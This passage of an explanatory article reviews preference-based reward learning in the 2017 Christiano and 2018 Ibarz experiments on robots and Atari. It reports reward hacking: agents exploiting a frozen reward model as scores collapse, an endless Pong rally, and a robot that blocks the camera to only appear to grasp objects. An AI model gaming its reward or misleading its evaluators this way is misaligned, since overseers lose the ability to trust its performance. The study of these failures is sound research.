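This matters if the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. The best policy is to get there as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to every reward turns −1 into +1, which makes it best never to reach the goal, but both reward functions predict the same answers to every query. If all episodes have the same length, the constant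 adds the same amount to every policy's undiscounted return and doesn't affect which is best. Removing early episode endings in the 2017 work therefore also made the constant harmless. Knox and colleagues suggested that poor results with episodes of varying length may partly explain why fixed lengths became common practice.

One remedy is to let clips continue after the episode ends, with a reward of zero for every extra timestep. Suppose the agent is still on its way to the goal throughout one three-step clip. In another, it reaches the goal after one step, and the other two steps are extra. Adding a constant c to the reward for each timestep before the episode ends raises the first clip's sum by 3c but the second's by only c. The constant no longer cancels when the sums are compared, so the labels provide information about it.

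Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, tried this in 30 randomly generated grid worlds, with simulated labels from a rival model of human choice. Under that model, the best action in every state should have a learned value of zero. The extra timesteps moved these values closer to zero, but not all the way. The researchers warned that even then, agents often end up with an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of an episode. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also reports that adding pairs of clips that reduce the problem led to near-optimal behaviour more often in all its datasets.

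Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry errors determine the reward of every possible step exactly. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because their proof allows comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length. These include comparing a single step with no steps at all, which shows whether the step's reward is above or below zero. They left the effect of restricting the lengths to future work.

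The theorem also depends on errors in the labels. An *oracle*, a simulated teacher that always prefers the clip with the higher summed true reward, makes no errors, so its labels don't determine the scale of the rewards. Suppose a reward model already ranks every pair correctly and gives tied clips equal sums. Doubling all its rewards doubles the difference between the sums in each pair, which lowers the loss further. The loss is 0.313 for a difference of 1, 0.127 for a difference of 2 and 0.00005 for a difference of 10, while the loss on ties stays at 0.693. No scale minimizes the loss, so without some other limit the rewards would keep growing for as long as training continued.

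Errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula remove this freedom. If people choose the better of two clips 73.1% of the time, the best-fitting difference between the clips' summed rewards is 1. A difference of 2 would predict 88%, and the average loss would rise from 0.582 to 0.665. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with several kinds of simulated teacher, multiplies the summed rewards by a number β that sets how reliable the teacher is. With β at 0 the teacher answers at random, and as β grows without limit the teacher becomes an oracle. The labels depend only on β times the reward, so a reliable teacher with small rewards can answer like an unreliable one with large rewards.

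Error-free labels can also fail to show how large rewards are relative to one another. In an example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better if the prize is 11, when it earns 0.5 on average, but worse if the prize is 9, when it averages −0.5. An oracle that compares single outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so its answers don't show which action is better. Skalse and colleagues likewise found that comparisons with Bradley-Terry errors contain more information about the reward than error-free ones, because the error rate depends on the size of the difference in reward. They stressed that this relies on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data.

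Ibarz and colleagues had the same difficulty on Atari. A simulated teacher gives the same answer whether it compares a reward of 10 with 11 or with 100. To learn how much more 100 is worth, the reward model needs other pairs with rewards in between. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, the reward model didn't learn from the comparisons how much more a completed rescue was worth than shooting enemies.

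The labels don't fully determine the scale or the constant, so the researchers set both by hand. They normalized the learned rewards to a mean of zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on the robots and 0.05 on Atari. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, but it does change how an agent learns. For instance, the Atari agents also received an entropy bonus, which would have had almost no effect if the rewards had been twenty times as large. Christiano and colleagues chose 0.05 to keep the settings they used for training on the game's real reward. Ibarz and colleagues found the same value by experiment and described deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the scale of the reward.

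### Allowing for careless answers

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people almost never make mistakes when one clip is much better than the other. At a difference of 10, the formula predicts one wrong answer in about 22,000. But a labeller who has compared hundreds of clips will sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the right answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers go to each clip, so the prediction becomes, as Ibarz and colleagues write it out,

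P′ = 0.9P + 0.05.

The correction lowers the probability in the example from 0.731 to 0.708. More importantly, it keeps P′ between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single label that contradicts the reward model adds at most −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Without the correction, such a label adds about 10 when the difference is 10, which is about the total from 32 correct labels at a difference of 1.

The assumption implies that people get 5% of the obvious comparisons wrong, since half of the random answers are right by chance. Ibarz and colleagues later measured mistakes in 5% to 10% of the labels in their experiments with people, so the figure was realistic but perhaps slightly low.

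*Label smoothing*, a common technique for training classifiers, looks similar but works differently. It changes the label instead of the prediction. The preferred clip gets 0.95 of the label and the other clip gets 0.05, even if the person had no doubts. The table shows the loss for a label that agrees with the reward model and for one that contradicts it:

| Difference between the sums | Agrees: plain loss | Agrees: random answers | Agrees: label smoothing | Contradicts: plain loss | Contradicts: random answers | Contradicts: label smoothing |
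|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.345 | 0.363 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| 2.94 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 3.00 | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 9.50 |

With label smoothing, the loss for an agreeing label is lowest when P is 0.95, which means a difference of log 19, or about 2.94. The loss rises if the difference grows beyond that. Each pair with a clear winner therefore has the same ideal difference, whether one clip was slightly better or much better. The pairs can't all reach it, because if clip A beats B by 2.94 and B beats C by 2.94, then A beats C by 5.88.

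With the random-answer correction, the loss for a label that agrees with the reward model falls towards 0.051 as the predicted difference in reward between the clips grows, without ever reaching it. The reward model can therefore represent large differences as large, but the correction doesn't determine the scale of the rewards when an oracle provides the labels.

The correction also changes how strongly a contradictory label pushes on the rewards. Under the plain loss, the push approaches its maximum of 1 as the difference grows. With the correction, it is 0.44 at a difference of 3 and less than 0.001 at a difference of 10, so the label has almost no effect. This helps when the person has made a mistake, but if the reward model strongly favors the wrong clip, a correct label will have almost no effect either. The correction is therefore safest when something else keeps the differences moderate.

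### Fitting a network to a few thousand labels

The reward model for the robots has two hidden layers of 64 units each, which gives it about 5,800 weights if its inputs are the cheetah's 17 observations and six torques. The researchers trained it on 700 labels. A far simpler model would have been enough for the standard robot tasks, since their true rewards are all quadratic functions of the observations and actions. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network so that the method would also work for behaviour with no simple formula, such as a backflip.

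For Atari, the network takes four consecutive images of 84 by 84 pixels as input. These pass through four convolutional layers with 16 filters each, which detect small visual patterns anywhere on the screen, then through a layer of 64 units to a single output, the reward. Without padding at the edges of the images, the network has about 64,500 weights, and it trained on at most the latest 3,000 labels at any time. A network of this size could memorize the labels without learning anything that applies to new clips.

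To detect memorization, the researchers held back 1/e of the labels (about 37%) when training each reward model and used them only to check its predictions. The fraction presumably comes from the random resampling, because a resample drawn with replacement and as large as the original set leaves out about 1/e of the labels on average.

The check controlled the strength of *L2 regularisation*, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The researchers adjusted it to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. In Ibarz and colleagues' version, the penalty factor starts at 0.0001. It grows by 0.1% per training step while the held-back loss is more than 50% above the training loss, and shrinks at the same rate while the gap is under 10%. The factor can double in about 700 steps, so it could adapt quickly within the 6,250 steps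 of reward model training between rounds of play. By keeping the weights small, L2 regularisation also limits the differences in predicted reward between clips, which would otherwise grow indefinitely with an oracle's labels.

The Atari networks also used *dropout*, which switches off a random half of a layer's outputs at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Batch normalisation kept each layer's outputs in a stable range.

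The agent's reward is the average of the three models' rewards. The labels don't determine the constant or the scale of a model's rewards, so these may differ between models, and a model whose rewards were ten times as large would dominate a plain average. The researchers therefore normalized each model's rewards separately before averaging. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models, such as those caused by a few odd labels in one resample, but not errors that all three share, such as rewarding a feature that accompanies the real goal in every clip.

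Ibarz and colleagues went back to a single reward model in 2018. In their tests, choosing queries by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, and training several models slowed down the updates. Instead, they added random noise to the images and penalized the square of each predicted reward. This penalty pulls the rewards directly towards zero, unlike a penalty on the weights, so it helps fix the constant and the scale that the comparisons leave undetermined.

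## 2017: what the labels achieved on robots and Atari games

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still produce a poor agent, so Christiano and colleagues judged their method by the true reward the agents collected. With 700 labels, the robots did almost as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 5,500 labels, the Atari results ranged from near-perfect play in Pong to never clearing the first level of Qbert.

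### Who supplied the reward

On every task the researchers compared agents trained on people's labels, an oracle's labels and the true reward. The gap in performance between the oracle-trained agents and those trained on the true reward shows what is lost by learning from comparisons, while the gap between agents trained on people's labels and those trained on the oracle's shows the effect of human judgement, including any goal people have that the true reward lacks. The researchers wanted to get close to ordinary reinforcement learning but did not expect to beat it, because there the agent receives a correct reward at every timestep.

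| | Robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human labels | 700, one run | 5,500, one run |
| Oracle labels | 350, 700 or 1,400, five runs each | 3,300, 5,500 and probably a larger budget, three runs each |
| True reward | five runs | three runs |

The Atari label budgets have to be pieced together because the 2017 paper gives inconsistent figures. Christiano and colleagues first give budgets of 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels, apparently repeating their sentence about the robots. They then discuss agents trained on 3,300 oracle labels, and Ibarz and colleagues later listed scores from the 2017 work for 3,300 and 5,500 labels.

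Every human result comes from a single run, which is weak evidence in deep reinforcement learning. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), by the programmer behind the GitHub reproduction, describes settings that worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square. Of three more runs with the same settings, only one learned the task. Small differences between the human and oracle results from 2017 could therefore easily be chance.

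One of the researchers labelled the clips for Reacher and the cheetah in place of the contractors. On the hopper, one contractor did not follow the planned labelling schedule, which made the agent's progress irregular.

### Removing hints about the task

The researchers removed early episode endings, the score display and the torque penalties. Early endings can reveal the task even without labels. Suppose an episode ends when the hopper falls, and an untrained reward model happens to give a small positive reward at every timestep. Longer episodes then earn more, so the hopper learns to stay upright before anyone has answered a query.

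Atari games still restarted when they ended, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that a game had ended, so for the agent, play was one continuous episode. For the oracle's labels, the researchers added a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong.

These changes also altered the tasks. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before it runs out of air. Ibarz and colleagues, who removed episode endings in the same way, found that their agents never learned to surface. The penalty for the end of the game was small, and an agent gained more than it lost by staying underwater and using the extra time to shoot. Scores from these experiments are therefore not directly comparable with those from the standard versions of the games.

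### Robots

With 700 labels, the agents' average performance nearly matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, but training was less stable and results varied more from run to run.

Depending on the task, 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 error-free labels from the oracle. That is a modest loss of efficiency, considering how little most of the labellers knew about the tasks.

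On the four-legged ant, human labels did significantly better than the oracle's. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to their instruction that contractors prioritize standing upright. An ant that can stand can more easily learn to run, so the instruction acted as *reward shaping*, which means rewarding useful steps towards a goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The advantage may have come more from the researchers' instructions than from the contractors' judgement. The experiments did not include an oracle that ranked clips by the same written rules, which could have distinguished the two effects.

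Later work suggests that whether human or simulated labels work better depends on when in training the agents are compared. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf and colleagues found that agents did better with human labels early in training and better with simulated labels at the end. They also found that the resulting agents could perform similarly even when people and the simulated teacher did not agree strongly.

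### Why 1,400 labels beat the true reward

Robots trained with 1,400 oracle labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This surprised the researchers, because the oracle's answers contain no information that the true reward lacks. They suggested that the learned reward is better shaped, because it also assigns reward to behaviour that usually leads to high reward.

OpenAI published videos of agents playing Atari games, with a bar showing the reward model's prediction of how much a person would approve of the current behaviour. According to OpenAI, the agents had learned to value oxygen in Seaquest and to anticipate rewards in Breakout and Pong. A reward that arrives before the ball hits its target could help an agent work out which action led to the hit, but the videos don't show whether it did.

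There are two reasons to doubt that shaping explains the robot result. The true rewards for running tasks are easy to learn from, because the cheetah, for example, is rewarded for its forward speed at every timestep. Shaping should also help more in games where points are rare, yet the agents trained on oracle labels mostly failed to beat ordinary reinforcement learning on Atari.

The robot comparison also changed more than the source of the reward. Christiano and colleagues describe the entropy bonus as an addition for agents that learn from the reward model, and they also rescaled the learned reward. In the conference version, they acknowledged that the bonus or subtle changes in the relative scale of rewards might account for the difference. They could have checked this simply by training on the true reward with the same bonus and scaling.

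Ibarz and colleagues ran a more direct test on nine Atari games, training new agents from scratch with finished reward models from successful runs. If a finished reward model makes learning easier, the new agents should have done better than the original ones, which learned from an unfinished model. They didn't do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in three because they exploited flaws in the learned reward. This test used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and no robots, so it doesn't rule out shaping in the 2017 result. But that result was a small advantage with five runs per condition and high variance, so shaping is only one possible explanation.

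### Atari game by game

The table gives the 2017 agents' approximate scores from Ibarz and colleagues, alongside Christiano and colleagues' comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning. The scores appear to come from agents trained on oracle labels, because the agent trained on human labels did well in Enduro.

| Game | 3,300 labels | 5,500 labels | Oracle labels compared with the true reward |
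|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | close in the end, but slower |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | never equal |
| SpaceInvaders | not listed | not listed | never equal, but often passed the first level |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | difficult to learn with either |

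An agent that matches ordinary reinforcement learning may play well in one game and poorly in another. A Pong game ends when one side has 21 points, so a score of 20 means the agent won almost every point. The expert game tester whose play Ibarz and colleagues used averaged −8 at Pong. In Seaquest, the same tester averaged about 74,000 points, against 1,200 for the agent. The labels conveyed the Seaquest reward well enough for the agent to match ordinary reinforcement learning, but neither agent played the game well.

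Increasing the number of labels from 3,300 to 5,500 more than doubled the score in Qbert and raised it by half in Seaquest, but did not change the scores in BeamRider, Pong or Breakout. Christiano and colleagues also mention a Breakout score of 50 "with enough labels", which suggests that they tested more than 5,500.

On most games, 5,500 human labels did as well as or slightly worse than the same number of oracle labels, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels. The researchers suggested three possible reasons for the shortfall: people make mistakes, contractors working on the same run may judge differently, and their uneven pace can concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations. The experiments did not measure how much each contributed.

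Qbert was the clearest failure for human labels. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours while avoiding enemies. The agent trained on human labels never learned to complete the first level, although agents trained on oracle labels eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. In their own account of the project, Leike and colleagues wrote that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, Qbert and Breakout. The paper, however, describes substantial improvement on Breakout.

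In Enduro, training on human labels worked much better than training on oracle labels or the true reward. A car driven at random rarely overtakes another, so A2C seldom got the experience it needed to learn from the true reward, and training on oracle labels had the same problem. The labellers tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing another car, so their answers rewarded the agent for getting closer. Leike and colleagues called the result superhuman.

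The Enduro result is better evidence for shaping than the small advantage on the robots, but it depends on the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues noted that it was comparable to the result from DQN, an off-policy algorithm, when trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues later combined DQN with 6,800 oracle labels and reached about 1,600 points without any demonstrations. The oracle's labels could therefore teach the game to an agent that got enough useful experience. In 2017, the human labelers mainly helped A2C overcome its poor exploration.

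### Behaviours without a programmed reward

All these tasks already had a reward, so the researchers also tried three behaviours that had none. They kept the same settings but gave the feedback themselves instead of hiring contractors.

The hopper learned to do backflips from 900 queries, labelled in less than an hour. It landed upright and repeated the flip consistently. The cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, also labelled in under an hour. The Enduro agent, trained with about 1,300 queries, kept almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of the episode, but changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

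With no true reward to measure, the researchers could judge success only by watching. For the backflip they also had something to compare with. OpenAI reported spending two hours writing a reward by hand, which amounts to

r = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s),

where b is the speed of backward rotation, h is height, p is the sum of each motor's action times its joint's speed, and s is the speed of sliding backwards. The formula rewards spinning backwards, and rewards it more when the hopper is high up and its motors are working hard. It contains no term for a clean landing. The hopper did flip, but OpenAI considered the result a lot less elegant than the one from human feedback.

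The backflip is only one behaviour, judged by the people who had developed the method, so the two hours are weak evidence of how long other rewards would take to write. It does show the kind of task for which comparisons are useful, because people can recognize a good backflip without having to describe it in terms of speeds and heights, as they would to write a formula.

Human judgement was also a weak point. In another OpenAI experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The evaluators couldn't judge depth from the video, which the researchers solved by adding thick white lines to the image as a visual aid. More labels on the original video would have made the problem worse, because each mistaken answer rewarded the robot for appearing to grasp the object.

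### Removing parts of the method

The researchers removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. These *ablations* used only oracle labels, 700 per run on the robots and about 5,500 on Atari, so they do not show how human labeling errors would affect each part.

In one test, the agent received all its labels before training and none afterwards. The results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally could go on forever.

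Christiano and colleagues explained that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An agent that plays Pong at random presumably loses far more points than it wins, so its clips provide plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little that scoring is good. Once the agent can return every ball, it avoids everything the reward model learned to penalize. An endless rally earns a true reward of 0, much better than losing but far below the 20 points reached by agents trained with continuing feedback.

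Leike and colleagues described the same behaviour as reward hacking. In their account, the reward model may overestimate the reward in situations that nobody has labelled, which makes rallying seem better than winning a point. The two explanations differ on whether the reward for scoring is too low or the reward for rallying too high, but new labels would correct either error, because a labeller who sees a rally next to a winning shot will choose the winning shot.

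Choosing queries at random instead of by the reward models' disagreement improved the results on some tasks. When the researchers trained one reward model instead of three, they also had to choose queries at random, because measuring disagreement requires more than one model. Comparing this test with the one that used random queries, not with the full method, therefore isolates the effect of averaging the three models' rewards.

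The researchers also removed L2 regularisation (the penalty on large weights) and relied on dropout alone. They had adopted the penalty, the three reward models and the allowance for random answers because early experiments suggested these helped. They plotted the results without the penalty but did not discuss them, and none of the listed ablations removed the allowance for random answers.

The GitHub reproduction had trouble with similar details. A mistake in normalizing the rewards and images delayed the project by a couple of months, even though the reward model predicted the labels well. The programmer later noticed that dropout was switching off different units for the two clips in a pair. Correcting this stopped the agent from learning, again with no visible change in the reward model's accuracy. Accuracy on the labels was therefore a poor guide to whether a change would help the agent.

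One test replaced comparisons with scores. The oracle gave the exact sum of the true reward over each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that sum by minimizing the squared error. Two exact sums contain more information than a single comparison, because they also determine which clip has the higher reward. On the robots, comparisons still worked much better.

Christiano and colleagues thought the varying size of the rewards was probably the cause. Suppose a clip of an untrained cheetah has a summed reward of 1 and a later clip has 60, and the reward model predicts both 10% too low. The squared errors are 0.01 and 36, so the later clip counts 3,600 times as much in training. The reward model would learn little about the differences between poor clips, which the agent needs at the start of training. With comparisons, a pair adds little to the loss once the model predicts a clearly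 higher reward for the better clip.

On Atari, the researchers limited each reward to between −1 and 1, so the reward model mostly had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative. Scores and comparisons then gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better. The advantage of comparisons on the robots seems to come from the squared error and the varying scale rather than from comparisons themselves. The test also didn't measure whether people can give consistent scores, since the oracle's scores were perfect.

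### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Training took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, which cost $700 a month, or about $25 per run. Because labeling and computing costs were similar, they argued that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns.

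The arithmetic supports this for the case they describe, where the total cost is $61. Halving the number of labels would save $18, or about 30%. Even with free labels, the run would still cost $25, or 41% of the original total.

But the estimate depends on cheap, fast labour. Ibarz and colleagues later gave a rate of 750 labels an hour, at which 5,000 labels take 6.7 hours and cost $48. If the task required a specialist at $50 an hour, five hours of labelling would cost $250, ten times as much as the computing. Halving the number of labels would then cut the total cost by 45%.

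Computing can also cost less than $25. In the GitHub reproduction, a Pong agent needed about ten hours and about $5 of computing to learn to beat the computer every time. The whole project cost about $850 in computing over eight months, because the programmer had to fix mistakes and repeat runs. An oracle can answer the queries in place of people during such trial runs on a benchmark, but on a new task without a true reward, people have to label each attempt, so failed runs use up labour as well as computing.

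The conference version leaves out the cost estimate and the claim of diminishing returns. Leike and colleagues took a different view in their account of the project, writing that the number of labels, several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, would have to come down before the method could work on real-world problems.

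## 2018: demonstrations, human error and frozen reward models in Atari

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tried to use human time more efficiently by having an expert play the Atari games before anyone compared clips. They also studied two things in more detail than in the 2017 experiments: what the reward model learned, and what happens when an agent trains on a frozen reward model, which people no longer correct.

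### Why start with demonstrations

An untrained agent presses buttons at random, so its clips may contain nothing worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which points are rare, two such clips will nearly always tie. The labeller can't reward a good move that the agent never makes, and without that reward, nothing trains the agent to make it.

Comparisons also convey information slowly. Ibarz and colleagues estimate a few hundred bits per hour, which fits their labelling speed of 750 queries an hour, since each query provides at most one bit. At 15 actions per second, an hour of play contains 54,000 actions, which could convey at most about 225,000 bits with 18 possible actions. Real play conveys far less because most actions are easy to predict from the ones before, but probably still much more than an hour of comparisons.

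An agent that copies an expert perfectly plays only as well as the expert, and in practice agents trained by imitation play most Atari games badly. Ibarz and colleagues therefore used demonstrations to get the agent started and comparisons to improve it further. The demonstrations came from an expert game tester, who played between three and nine episodes of each game. At 15 timesteps per second, they ranged from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Qbert.

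### The training procedure

The agent used a version of DQN, which estimates a value Q for every action, meaning the discounted reward that should follow if the agent takes it. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value. To learn from demonstrations, the algorithm adds a *margin loss* at every timestep the expert played:

L = max over a of [Q(a) + m(a)] − Q(expert's action),

where m(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. If the expert's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative 1.5, the loss is 1.5 + 1 − 2.0 = 0.5. It reaches zero once the expert's action leads by at least 1.

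Training then went through these steps:

1. The agent trained on the demonstrations for 20,000 batches. The reward model was still untrained and gave small random rewards, so the useful guidance came from the margin loss.
2. The agent played the game, and the program drew 500 random pairs of clips from this play for the labeller.
3. The reward model trained on the labels for 50,000 batches of 16 pairs.
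4. The agent trained on the demonstrations for another 60,000 batches, now with rewards from the trained reward model.
5. The agent played for 100,000 timesteps while learning from the reward model, the labeller compared clips from this play, and the reward model trained for 6,250 batches. This round repeated 500 times, for a total of 50 million timesteps.

The reward model stayed fixed within each round, whereas in 2017 it could change at any time. Human labellers answered in batches about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. The reward model trained on all the labels so far, not just the latest 3,000.

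To avoid outdated rewards in the replay buffer, Ibarz and colleagues did not store rewards there. Instead, the reward model computed them each time the agent drew a batch.

The expert's timesteps, however, stayed in the buffer permanently. Two conference reviewers of Ibarz and colleagues' paper questioned this, because a poor demonstration would keep pulling the agent towards poor play. The researchers tried phasing out the margin loss during training. Scores rose in Enduro, where the tester had played badly, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depended on the demonstrations.

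### Labels without a labeller

Some experiments also used the demonstrations to create labels automatically. The program paired each clip from the first batch of queries with a random clip from the demonstrations and labeled the demonstration clip as preferred. The 500 initial queries contain 1,000 clips, so this produced 1,000 extra labels without any human work.

These labels assume that the expert always does better than the agent. That can be wrong for a single pair, such as when the expert is walking down an empty corridor, but it should hold on average if the expert plays well. The benefit is greatest where points are rare. An oracle labels two clips without points as a tie, even if one shows the expert on the way to a treasure, while the automatic label trains the reward model to prefer the expert's route.

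Automatic labels raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore. They made no significant difference in most other games. They lowered scores in Breakout because the tester never used the best strategy of knocking a tunnel through the bricks and letting the ball bounce behind them.

### Scores in nine games

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 experiments. The researchers left out SpaceInvaders, for which they had no demonstrations, and added the three games that are hard to explore. They compared imitation alone, labels alone, and labels combined with demonstrations, with or without automatic labels. The full budget was 6,800 labels, and the smaller budgets were 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. An oracle answered the queries in most experiments, with three runs for each combination.

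The table gives average scores with the full label budget. The agents in the last two columns used demonstrations, and those in the last column received the game's own reward.

| Game | Expert tester | Labels only | Labels, demonstrations and automatic labels | True reward and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
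| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Labels combined with demonstrations beat imitation in every game except Private Eye, where labels made the agent much worse than pure imitation unless the researchers added automatic labels. The paper's abstract, however, reports an improvement in only seven games. Its discussion section gives the same figure for agents trained with about 1,000 comparisons, so the abstract's figure probably refers to the smallest label budget. The combination beat imitation in every condition in six games.

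Demonstrations mattered most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. With demonstrations, 1,133 labels produced a better Qbert agent than 6,800 labels without them. One demonstration episode was often enough for a significant improvement, and half the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them. One reviewer had asked whether labellers would do better to spend their time on extra demonstrations. This quick saturation suggests that more games by the same player would not be a better use of their time.

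Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. The full label budget takes about nine hours at 750 labels an hour. With half that budget plus demonstrations and automatic labels, the worst relative result across the games was better than the median result with the full budget and no demonstrations.

Ibarz and colleagues claimed superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, but they compared the agents with the tester, who lost at Pong. The agents' average score in Breakout was also above the tester's, but scores varied widely between runs and the researchers did not count that game. In the other six games, the agents scored well below the tester. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, attributed this partly to the margin loss, which favours the demonstrator's actions over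 all others. But agents trained on the true reward also scored below the tester in five of those six games, so flaws in the learned reward can't fully explain the low scores.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made a large difference too. With labels alone, DQN scored 3,000 in BeamRider and 100 in Breakout, compared with 10,000 and 20 for the 2017 agents. More labels did not always help DQN. In Qbert, its score fell from 7,800 with 3,400 labels to 5,800 with 6,800, though three runs per condition are too few to conclude much from this drop.

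### Comparing the learned reward with the score

An agent can score badly because its reward is wrong or because it fails to maximize a correct reward. To separate these causes, the researchers took agents and reward models from the end of successful runs and let the agents play without further training. They cut the play into stretches and plotted the learned reward for each stretch against its game score. Comparisons don't determine the reward's scale or additive constant, so a perfect reward model would put all the points on a straight line, whatever its slope.

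They used stretches of 25 timesteps, the length of one clip, and of 1,000 timesteps, a little over a minute of play. In Enduro, the points fell close to a straight line for reward models trained on human labels and for those trained on the oracle's labels, especially over the longer stretches.

In Qbert, over 25 timesteps, the reward model trained on the oracle's labels distinguished covering one tile from covering two, but the one trained on human labels did not. People presumably saw two clips of successful hopping and didn't count tiles. Over 1,000 timesteps both models agreed well with the score, probably because an agent that keeps hopping successfully covers many tiles however the reward model counts them. Hero showed a similar pattern. A reviewer had worried that an oracle can tell 23 points from 24 when a person can't. In these two games, missing such differences had little effect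 on how well the learned reward agreed with the score over long stretches.

### Where human labels fell behind

The researchers hired contractors without experience in reinforcement learning and told them, as in 2017, to judge only what the clips showed. The researchers tested human labels only with demonstrations and without automatic labels, using budgets of 6,800 and 3,400 labels. Human labels did better than the oracle's only in BeamRider. They gave similar results in most games but clearly worse ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. As in 2017, each human result comes from a single run.

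In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this priority and sometimes rewarded the agent for letting the ball drop, because the ball was easy to hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers penalized deaths, although dying doesn't lower the game score. The agent learned to avoid dying by staying passive, which made treasure harder to find.

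Labellers also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues called "reward pits", where the agent repeats the same fruitless behaviour. The preference could have helped in the games with rare points, much as rewarding progress towards the next car had helped in Enduro in 2017.

A likely explanation is that the learned reward depends only on the last four images. Suppose labellers like to see the agent approach a ladder, and the reward model learns to give 0.1 for every timestep near it. A key with a reward of 3 is 20 timesteps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the key is worth 3 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 2.5 when the agent sets out, but the agent loses about 3.3 in discounted ladder reward over the 40-timestep round trip. It therefore gets more reward by staying at the ladder forever. The labellers meant to reward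 the approach as a step towards something else, but four images don't show whether the agent has already taken that step many times.

### Deliberately wrong labels

Human labels differ from an oracle's because people make mistakes and because they have different ideas of good play. To isolate the effect of mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues made the oracle give wrong answers at various rates, with the full label budget and no automatic labels. They had found mistakes in 5% to 10% of labels in the human experiments, which would mean 340 to 680 wrong answers in a run with 6,800 labels.

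Error rates in that range had little effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward model has few informative labels to offset the wrong ones. Labelling slips therefore explain part of the poor human result in that game. They don't seem to explain the results in Pong and Breakout, where the labellers' preference for hitting the ball is a more plausible cause.

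Random mistakes partly cancel out as labels accumulate, and the reward model already allows for 10% random answers. But if the labellers share a preference, more labels only lead the reward model to learn it more precisely. In Pong, the score did improve with more human labels, so even there the labellers' preference was not the only obstacle.

### Training new agents on a frozen reward model

In their most influential test, the researchers froze the reward model from the best run with the full label budget in each game, then trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million timesteps.

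The new agents did much worse than the original ones in three games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these games, the new agent learned to play at first, then found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. The predicted reward then climbed while the game's score collapsed. This is reward hacking, and anyone watching only the predicted reward would have thought training was going well.

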